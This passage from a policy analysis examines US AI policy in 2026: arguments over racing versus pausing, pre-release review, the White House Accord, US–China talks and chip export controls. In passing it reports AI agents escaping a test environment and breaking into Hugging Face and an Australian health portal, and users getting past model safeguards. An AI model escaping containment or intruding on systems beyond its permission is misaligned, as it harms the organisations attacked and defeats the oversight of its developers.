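Clayton's claim that the leading country can handle the risks better is more plausible for attacks by a rival than for accidents. The United States was ahead in July, and OpenAI's agents still escaped from their test environment. The leading country also meets each new danger first, so it can't learn from others' mistakes. A lead gives developers time to work on safety, but only if they are willing to let the lead shrink a little. Clayton therefore needs to give a figure for how large a lead is enough, because without one developers can always find a reason to delay that work.

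Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes the related criticism that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. This fairly describes how the argument works in politics, but it does not show that primacy is unimportant.

Much of the disagreement is probably about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI is almost completely good will see little risk in racing and a large benefit in winning, as in the lower-risk case of the worked example, while someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction will see little value in winning.

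### American models as a defence

Bessent makes a narrower argument about security. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that foreign models, most of them Chinese, were dangerous and growing in number, and that the United States would be safest if its own laboratories stayed ahead.

The argument works best for cybersecurity. If defenders have a capable model first, they can use it to find and repair software flaws before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. Anthropic's Mythos model can find such flaws. The company at first declined to release it publicly because it could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, and later released it with restrictions, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

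But Bessent's argument for building strong models also supports delaying their release. Once a flaw is found, a hospital may still need months to update its systems. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers get it on the same day as the hospital. A strong model protects people only if defenders have it long enough before others do to make these repairs.

The administration acted on the second of these concerns in June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks. Officials evidently thought leaving two of the country's best models in service during that period was riskier than withdrawing them.

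The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that the United States can counter Chinese AI only by speeding up, and that even a 30-day wait before a release gives China more time to steal American technology. It concedes that the wait also gives institutions time to protect themselves. The theft argument is weaker than it looks, because thieves can steal a model's files before or after its release, and a later release delays copying by distillation.

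Bessent's argument does not address accidents caused by American models either. A stronger American model might help a hospital block a break-in by another model from the same company, but containing that other model in the first place would take fewer resources.

### The price of slowing down

Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the summit he had credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth". He also claimed commitments of $22.2 trillion in new investment in the United States, and $25 trillion in new wealth up to 1 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

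Those totals are poor evidence of what a limit on AI would cost. They are the president's own figures for the whole economy, and $22.2 trillion is roughly two-thirds of what the United States produces in a year. He attributed the gains to tax cuts, deregulation and trade agreements. Some of the announced commitments may also never be carried out.

The cost depends on the rule. Audits and incident reports cost a company some staff time and perhaps a few weeks' delay. A pause would cost much more, but it would mainly postpone the benefits of AI. Suppose those benefits are worth $20 trillion today and a pause delays all of them by six months. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the loss is

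$20 trillion × (1 − 1.05^(−0.5)) ≈ $0.48 trillion

That is still a lot of money, but if the feared catastrophe would wipe out the whole $20 trillion, the pause would pay for itself by making it about 2.5 percentage points less likely, even without counting lives. A pause would have to last a little over two years to cost $2 trillion.

The calculation leaves out some costs. If investors expected a six-month pause to become permanent, share prices could fall much further and companies might cancel data centres. If China did not pause too, Chinese companies would gain some of the benefits that a mutual pause would only delay. A permanent ban on the most capable systems could easily cost trillions if those systems would have been safe. Trump's objection is therefore stronger against the Sanders–Casar ban than against a short mutual pause, and very weak against testing rules.

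### Sovereignty

Critics use "globalist" for people they believe would hand national decisions to international bodies. In AI policy, they fear that foreign officials, some from hostile governments, would decide what American companies may build. Kratsios's complaint about centralised control is a more formal version of this fear.

Existing UN bodies cannot impose AI limits on the United States, because the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue have no binding powers and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions. A limit could bind the country only if its own government accepted it. The sovereignty objection is therefore mainly about the power a future body might gain, or about political pressure to follow rules that the United States never formally accepted.

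It has more substance when the subject is verification. A serious check on a training limit could require foreign inspectors, or instruments they trust, at American data centres. The United States has accepted similar intrusions before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside a rocket plant in Utah, and the United States stationed inspectors outside one in the Soviet Union. President Reagan, who signed the treaty, thought gaining access to Soviet sites justified giving Soviet inspectors access to American ones.

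The administration also works with other governments when it can choose them and set the agenda. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and the supply chains behind AI. In 2025 APEC's members, which include the United States, approved a joint pact on AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Neither agreement limited American models. The two examples suggest that the administration mainly cares about who makes the rules and whether they slow American companies.

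Other countries have sovereignty too. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health portal, Australia had no say in how the company had tested the agent. That gives the Australian government a reasonable interest in how the US government regulates OpenAI, though it does not entitle Australia to regulate a company in San Francisco.

### Whether China would keep its word

Many opponents of an agreement expect China to cheat. Trump gave a different reason in September, when he wrote that leaving AI "exactly where it is" was "China's position also". If he is right, there is nothing to negotiate because neither side wants limits.

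Xi's remarks on the same day fit poorly with Trump's claim that Xi would refuse a specific limit. Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* took as some openness to setting boundaries. Such a general remark doesn't commit China to anything, so Trump may have been right. But in November Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. Either Xi's view or Trump's account of it had changed in eight weeks.

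The worry about cheating has some basis in past agreements. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that it bought only 58 per cent of the total it had promised, and none of the extra. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer such attacks for a time, but by 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had broken the agreement.

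Outsiders noticed both breaches, using trade statistics to spot the missing purchases and security companies' work to trace the attacks. The record is therefore a reason to expect some cheating, but also some evidence that American observers can catch it. That evidence applies less to AI training, which doesn't appear in published customs data. The record is also hard to reconcile with the president's own diplomacy, since "joint guardrails" would do little if he were sure that Xi would ignore them.

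### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Finally, the administration argues that the United States already manages the risks without new laws or treaties. It relies mainly on a security review of models before release and a set of promises about how companies supervise themselves.

The review began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 because of concern about Mythos. Companies may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August. They met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it.

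Outsiders know little about how the tests work because the administration classified the framework and had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Blaze, relaying reporting by Axios, says officials review closed models that could threaten national security, while open-source models are exempt. Officials examine each model in a secure environment, and the company's employees have limited use of it for the 30 days.

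That exemption is awkward for Bessent's argument because the review would not cover the leading Chinese open-weight models, which he considers dangerous. The exemption has a practical reason, since an American official cannot hold back a model that a company in Hangzhou has already put online. But it means that the review would mainly restrict American companies, and the administration objects to such one-sided rules elsewhere.

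The timing is also a problem, because a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an earlier test. The review is better suited to the risk of outsiders misusing a model once it is on sale.

Voluntary, classified review has some advantages. Classified tests are harder for a company to train its models to pass, and officials can use intelligence that no outside laboratory has. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been through the process, which the Commerce Department manages. The review also carries more weight because the same department recently forced two models offline.

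The other arrangement covers more of a model's life. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- controls inside the company that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
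- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks independently
- a committee of independent board directors who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Because the controls apply during training, they would have covered the July break-in. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each signatory can therefore choose who examines it and, within reason, what the examiner looks for. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the promises as voluntary.

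Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and helps lead its AI task force, offers two defences of this approach. One is that Congress would be legislating on a "static set of knowledge" and its rules would soon be obsolete. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but Congress could require testing and have an agency set and update the methods, as Cantwell's framework would do.

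His other defence is that companies could face legal liability. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells directors that a control has failed and the company assures investors that it works, investors may be able to sue, which gives the promises some legal force. However, securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares. A hospital that lost its database to a stray agent would need another basis for a claim, and a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous practice to its investors could continue it.

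In early December it was too soon to judge the Accord by its results. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold the first board committee reviews by the end of January.

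Even some of the Accord's signatories want more than it contains. Amodei's November essay called for compulsory risk assessments and audits, and for restrictions on developing or deploying models that fail safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Ansari replied that Congress should pause advanced development and ban superintelligence before 2027, VOA reported. The six leaders wrote in the Accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

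No Chinese company signed the Accord. Voluntary measures can answer calls for domestic regulation, but they cannot replace an agreement with Beijing unless the administration believes that Chinese models pose no serious risk of accidents. Bessent, however, has called those models dangerous.

### Factions and industry influence

Kupor told Axios that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, but officials differ somewhat on how to do it. According to Curi, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the August review. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, are wary of it. They fear that a slowdown or new rules would leave the leading companies with less competition. Vance made the same point in Paris, and it has some merit,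 since OpenAI can afford a compliance department more easily than a company with 20 employees can. Most current proposals cover only the largest developers to try to address this objection.

The Pentagon and the White House have also treated Anthropic differently. After a dispute over safeguards in models the military wanted, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which bars the military from using its products. Meanwhile, the White House was working with Anthropic on the June order, according to 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*, a CNN report.

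On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate all this. Its leaders are Clayton, Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and they report to Trump and Wiles. Within 120 days they must assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. Under their charter, they must also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other AI failures, and suggest improvements under existing powers, Cybernews reports. The US government would need such improvements before it could send China a timely warning.

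Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His appointment fits the administration's reliance on audits and boards. He told CNBC that Americans should not see halting development as a good strategy, according to the Hungarian report *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* in Népszava. He used to sit on the board of Apollo, an investment company that has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure, according to the same report.

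The industry and the administration have other well-documented ties. Several sources told CNN that AI companies worked closely with the White House on drafting the June order and the review framework. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the podcast he co-hosts helped stage the event at which Trump announced the Action Plan. Meta, Google, Amazon and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump.

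This access makes it reasonable to ask whose interests the policy serves, but it does not show that money determined the policy. Several of the companies, including OpenAI, have asked for more federal regulation than Trump has been willing to support. OpenAI's policy chief called in August for Congress to set national standards. The industry and Trump agree more closely on state regulation. In November 2025 Trump demanded a single federal standard and warned that a patchwork of state rules would let China "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). He has therefore cited competition with China to argue against regulation by American states as well as by international bodies. Congress has not yet passed the federal standard he asked for.

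### Since Shenzhen

The administration had preferred to leave developers alone, but it reversed course with the June order. In September, the White House agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China.

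The statement came one day after he had denounced globalist regulation. The two are compatible if he objects to rules made by many governments but would accept a bargain between himself and Xi. That reading fits his general preference for dealing with other leaders in person, but fits less well with his rejection of "anything to control or stifle" the technology. His remarks are too loose for any single phrase to be strong evidence of his position.

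Domestic politics may have played a part. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. The interviews ended the day before he signed the Accord, so they do not measure the reaction to it. KJZZ reports that in November, midterm voters from both parties showed they opposed unchecked data-centre growth, and a series of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House cyber director.

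So far, only his statements have changed. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| Rung | The administration's position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Talks | Accepts them, and has agreed to a dialogue |
| Incident channel | Accepts it in principle; the two governments are still setting it up |
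| Common testing standards | Willing to compare methods with China; supports testing and audits at home if they are voluntary |
| Limits | Refuses a pause, a ban or a cap on development; says it agrees with Xi that people must stay involved in major military decisions |
| Limits with verification | Refuses, since it rejects the limits themselves |

"Joint guardrails" could belong on the third rung or the fourth. Bessent's hope of exchanging best practices for testing and Trump's condition that rules not destroy trillions of dollars of value both suggest the third. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the day Trump announced it.

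## What China wants, and the dispute over chips

Trump claimed in September that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He may be right about limits, since the Chinese government's main AI policy documents do not ask for a pause, a ban or a cap on development. Beijing disagrees with him on most other points. It wants international rules for AI, a central role for the UN and wide access to the technology for poorer countries. It also wants Washington to stop restricting the chips that Chinese companies need, but Congress is close to tightening those restrictions.

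### What Beijing asks for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's basic position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry called for testing AI systems according to their risk, and for AI that people can monitor and trace and always control. It supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also said every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly covers American export controls.

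At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese hosts published a longer programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). According to China Daily, it includes a system for testing AI risks, as well as platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Mutual recognition would be a common testing standard, going further than the exchange of best practices that Bessent described.

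China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no member of the European Union, signed its founding agreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026). The organisation's main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI faster. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty, and the aims stated in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) do not include inspecting AI models.

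Xi does not seem to mean "human control" as a limit on AI development, though it could in principle be one: if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a rule that AI must always stay under human control forbids building one. He told the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that countries should keep control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which they can set up while their companies keep developing AI (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the same speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American controls.

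Xi's support for open-source AI would make limits harder to agree on. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cap on capabilities would therefore have to bar Chinese companies from publishing any model above it, and China would have to give up part of what it offers developing countries.

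China made that offer again at the September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. In *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I* (2026), Xi invited the members to take part in WAICO. The next day he proposed a China-led open-source AI community. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα προτείνει κοινότητα ανοικτού κώδικα AI στους BRICS* (2026) pointed out that he left out the international debate on AI's safety risks. He did raise those risks with Trump in Shenzhen two months later. The summit's joint declaration did not mention the open-source community, so some members may have doubts about a Chinese-led scheme.

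Xi (2026), in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, also said that "international rules must be written by all countries". A cap that Washington and Beijing negotiated alone would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But China has joined a two-country dialogue, so it probably treats the principle as an aim for the UN rather than a bar to dealing directly with the United States.

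### Whether anyone in China has endorsed a pause

The official texts come closest to urging restraint in the Shanghai chair's statement, which asks leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to equip their models with guardrails. The statement is not binding, and the request burdens China relatively little because most frontier AI companies are American.

Chinese officials sometimes compare safety measures to brakes. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes do not work. This is an argument for safety measures as a way to develop AI faster, and it does not ask anyone to slow down.

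Some of China's best-known scientists have gone much further. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Zhang and other Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

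These scientists have some standing with the leadership, and Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. But equally prominent American scientists have signed the same statements without changing Trump's policy. Chinese officials may discuss limits in private, and the absence of limits from their public documents does not show that they would refuse an offer. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* reported in May that analysts thought Beijing unlikely to agree to significant guardrails.

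### Testing and registration at home

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

The tests mostly concern a model's output. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines the state. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The standard also penalises a model that refuses too many harmless questions.

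There is decent evidence that officials enforce these rules against public services. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, some of them unregistered. These self-reported figures are little evidence of whether the regulator tests leading models for help with biological weapons or for attempts to escape human control. A separate government-backed safety framework covers loss of control, but it is voluntary.

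The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without passing the test. The American pre-release review has much the same gap, so it did not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If the two governments agreed on a limit, Beijing would need new rules for training, although it could probably impose them faster than Congress could.

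### Export controls and the H200 sales

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. They now cover any chip with too much total processing power or too much processing power for its area. The second test stops buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), officials would normally refuse licences for China, and the rules also applied to foreign branches of companies headquartered there.

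Trump loosened the export controls for one class of chip. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The conditions in the Federal Register limited sales to China to half of what the seller shipped to American customers and required the buyer to screen its own users. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue.

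By 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None had shipped by then. In the second quarter Nvidia earned less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and has since stopped selling the H200 there.

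Sales were low partly because Beijing had been restricting imports of American chips. The large H200 sales that critics warned of have not happened so far. The critics could still be right to oppose the licences, which would have given Chinese developers a great deal of computing power if Beijing had let them buy the chips.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them by paying a data centre in, for example, Malaysia or Singapore to run its calculations. The chips never entered China, and the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules. On 16 November the department reversed that advice in an interim rule issued at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced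 AI Chips* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals the combined power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. An operator that already serves such a customer has 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also generally need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is.

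A rough calculation shows what the threshold permits. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 per cent of that in training, so 750 chips give

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the minimum for a frontier model, would take just over a year. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run models for customers or train small ones, but it would struggle to train a frontier model. The United States has in effect limited the compute Chinese developers can use at foreign data centres, while American developers face no equivalent limit. The rule also seems inconsistent with the earlier licences, which covered more than a thousand times as many chips.

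The department says its 2023 rules already barred this kind of rental, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's lawyers are less sure it has the authority, because it had asked Congress for a new law to regulate remote access. A data centre that loses a large Chinese customer might challenge that authority in court.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

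### The chip bills

Three bills would write tighter controls into law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Each covers a different way Chinese companies can get computing power.

| Route to computing power | Rule in early December 2026 | What Congress would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying the best chips | The Commerce Department may refuse or grant a licence | AI Overwatch Act: no sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a power for Congress to block licences |
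| Renting chips abroad | Suppliers need a licence above the November threshold | AI Overwatch Act: restrictions on remote access in statute |
| Smuggling | Illegal, but officials often cannot tell where a chip has gone | Chip Security Act: a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips |
| Making chips in China | The United States and some allies restrict sales of the machines | Match Act: pressure on allies to match American controls, then US rules that reach their companies |

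Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has pressed for action for months. On the Senate floor before the September summit, he urged Trump to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026). During Xi's visit, he complained that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history and that the Biden administration had let critical technology go abroad.

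A scandal at Nvidia then helped Schumer's case. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US officials were investigating over chips sent to China. US intelligence officials suspected that she worked for Beijing. China denied this. On 10 November Schumer called for Congress to pass all three bills and for an immediate briefing of the intelligence committees, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*. Two weeks later he accused Huang of breaking export law, according to NDTV's *Democrat Accuses Nvidia CEO Of Violating US Export Control Law* (2026).

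Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but he maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Diversion is a good reason to track chips but a weaker reason to ban licensed sales, because smuggling bypasses the licensing system.

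The bills got the last committee approval they needed on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses had already agreed and expected to release the text within days. Neither house had yet passed the package. Some details are uncertain until the text is out. For example, Lau and colleagues describe the revised AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, whereas Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months.

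The White House has not endorsed the bills, though it contributed the provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Last year the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a milder chip measure from the defence package. This time the bills are past the stage at which the administration usually asks for final changes. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to defence funding.

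The companies' best argument against the bills is that if American chips disappear from China, Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will get a protected market in which to improve its own chips. That is a real long-term drawback, but Beijing is already creating such a market by discouraging imports, so continued American sales might not prevent it. Industry groups also argue that a tracking requirement would make foreign customers distrust American technology. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can track its chips.

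### Distillation and the gap in capability

Chip controls do not stop a company from distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. Distillation takes a very large number of questions but much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

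Those numbers come from a company that wants tighter controls, and they do not show how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1, the model that made it famous in 2025, although it acknowledged that its web training data contained text generated by other companies' models. It is also legally unclear whether training on another company's model outputs is "theft". In their terms of service, American developers forbid rivals to do this, but it is doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in the outputs.

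A ban on distillation would be hard to negotiate because it would mostly restrain China. American companies have less to learn from Chinese models, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or American models. In April, Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to its model Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor relayed.

Estimates of the remaining gap depend on the measure used. Epoch AI puts it at about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, using a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. The two findings are compatible, because a user may hardly notice a difference that took developers months to achieve. Neither covers unreleased models, and both predate the American releases of the summer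 and autumn.

The gap also does not measure what the controls have achieved, because it is hard to say how large it would have been without them. Chinese developers would have had more chips and probably better models, but they might also have put less effort into efficient training and domestic hardware.

### Whether the controls give Washington leverage

The argument for using export controls as leverage is that China wants chips and chipmaking machines that the United States can withhold, so Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a verified limit on AI.

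The United States has used export controls to win concessions from China before. In late 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that would have extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, after talks in which China suspended its own curbs on rare earths, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). This is fair evidence that Beijing will bargain over export controls. But the deal concerned trade, and China also had leverage because American manufacturers depend on its rare earths.

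The evidence from 2026 is less favourable. Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls at the Beijing summit in May. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that relief from the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic suppliers even when their products are worse, and the controls help it do that. China's slow uptake of the H200 supports this reading. So does its agreement, noted in MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), to revive talks on AI without any relief on chips.

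Washington may have more leverage over chipmaking machines than over chips. The Dutch company ASML, whose equipment prints circuits onto silicon, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Chinese chipmakers evidently still need foreign tools. Chinese officials also seem to care about rented computing power, since they objected to the November rule.

For the controls to give the US leverage, the president must also be able to relax them. Senate Democrats reported that Schumer and others in their party urged Trump in October 2025 not to negotiate away technology that protects national security. The three bills would make it much harder for him to negotiate it away. If Congress writes the controls into law, they may slow Chinese developers for longer, but diplomats will have less to offer China.

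### Whether the controls make Beijing distrust limits

The opposite claim is that the controls lead Chinese leaders to see any American proposal for limits as another attempt to hold them back. Plenty of Chinese statements support this, from the language about "coercive measures" in 2023 to Xi's complaint in Shanghai about national security. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks on AI because it feared losing the race, and expected tighter controls to follow. Two months later the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips.

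Commentators in state media may not reflect what Xi believes, and a government has reasons to express suspicion it does not feel. China published its 2023 initiative within days of the American decision to tighten the chip rules, so it is unclear what Beijing would have proposed without those rules. A country that is behind also has reasons to resist a freeze even if it trusts the other side completely, as the race models predict.

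The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Three days after the Commerce Department issued the November rule, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. But China gives up little by agreeing to talks and an incident channel. It would give up much more by accepting a limit on AI development, and it would have to consider what happens to the controls afterwards. If they stayed in place under a joint pause, American developers would resume development with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, and Beijing would see the pause as a way to preserve the American lead.

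The controls could give Washington some leverage and also increase Beijing's distrust. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether Washington offers to ease them in return for a limit on AI development. Chinese leaders would have an incentive to accept a limit if the United States promised to ease specific restrictions once inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to it, but they have no such incentive if the controls will stay in place whatever China does.

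### Legislators who want both

Many members of Congress want both negotiations with China and tighter export controls. Elizabeth Warren signed the letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause with China and is also a sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reported that she wants to deny China both chips and the machines that make them, and to have every exported chip tagged so officials can tell where it went. In a statement on a Trump–Xi summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed talks about keeping advanced models from non-state groups, but warned that such talks must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender".

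Combining talks with chip export controls makes sense for the less ambitious forms of cooperation. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI agent while one refuses to sell the other chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline during a strict technology embargo. The controls also insure against failed talks by preserving an American lead.

Chip controls are harder to combine with talks when the aim is a pause. Warren and her colleagues would be asking China to stop developing advanced AI while Congress tried to ensure that it could not catch up. Sanders's data-centre bill comes closest to resolving this, since it would let a country regain access to American chips by adopting its own protections. The chip bills could do something similar by allowing the president to ease controls once China had complied with a verified agreement. Schumer would probably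 object that this makes chip controls negotiable again, and he would be right, but without such an offer it is hard to see what Beijing would gain by agreeing.

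## How limits on AI development could be checked

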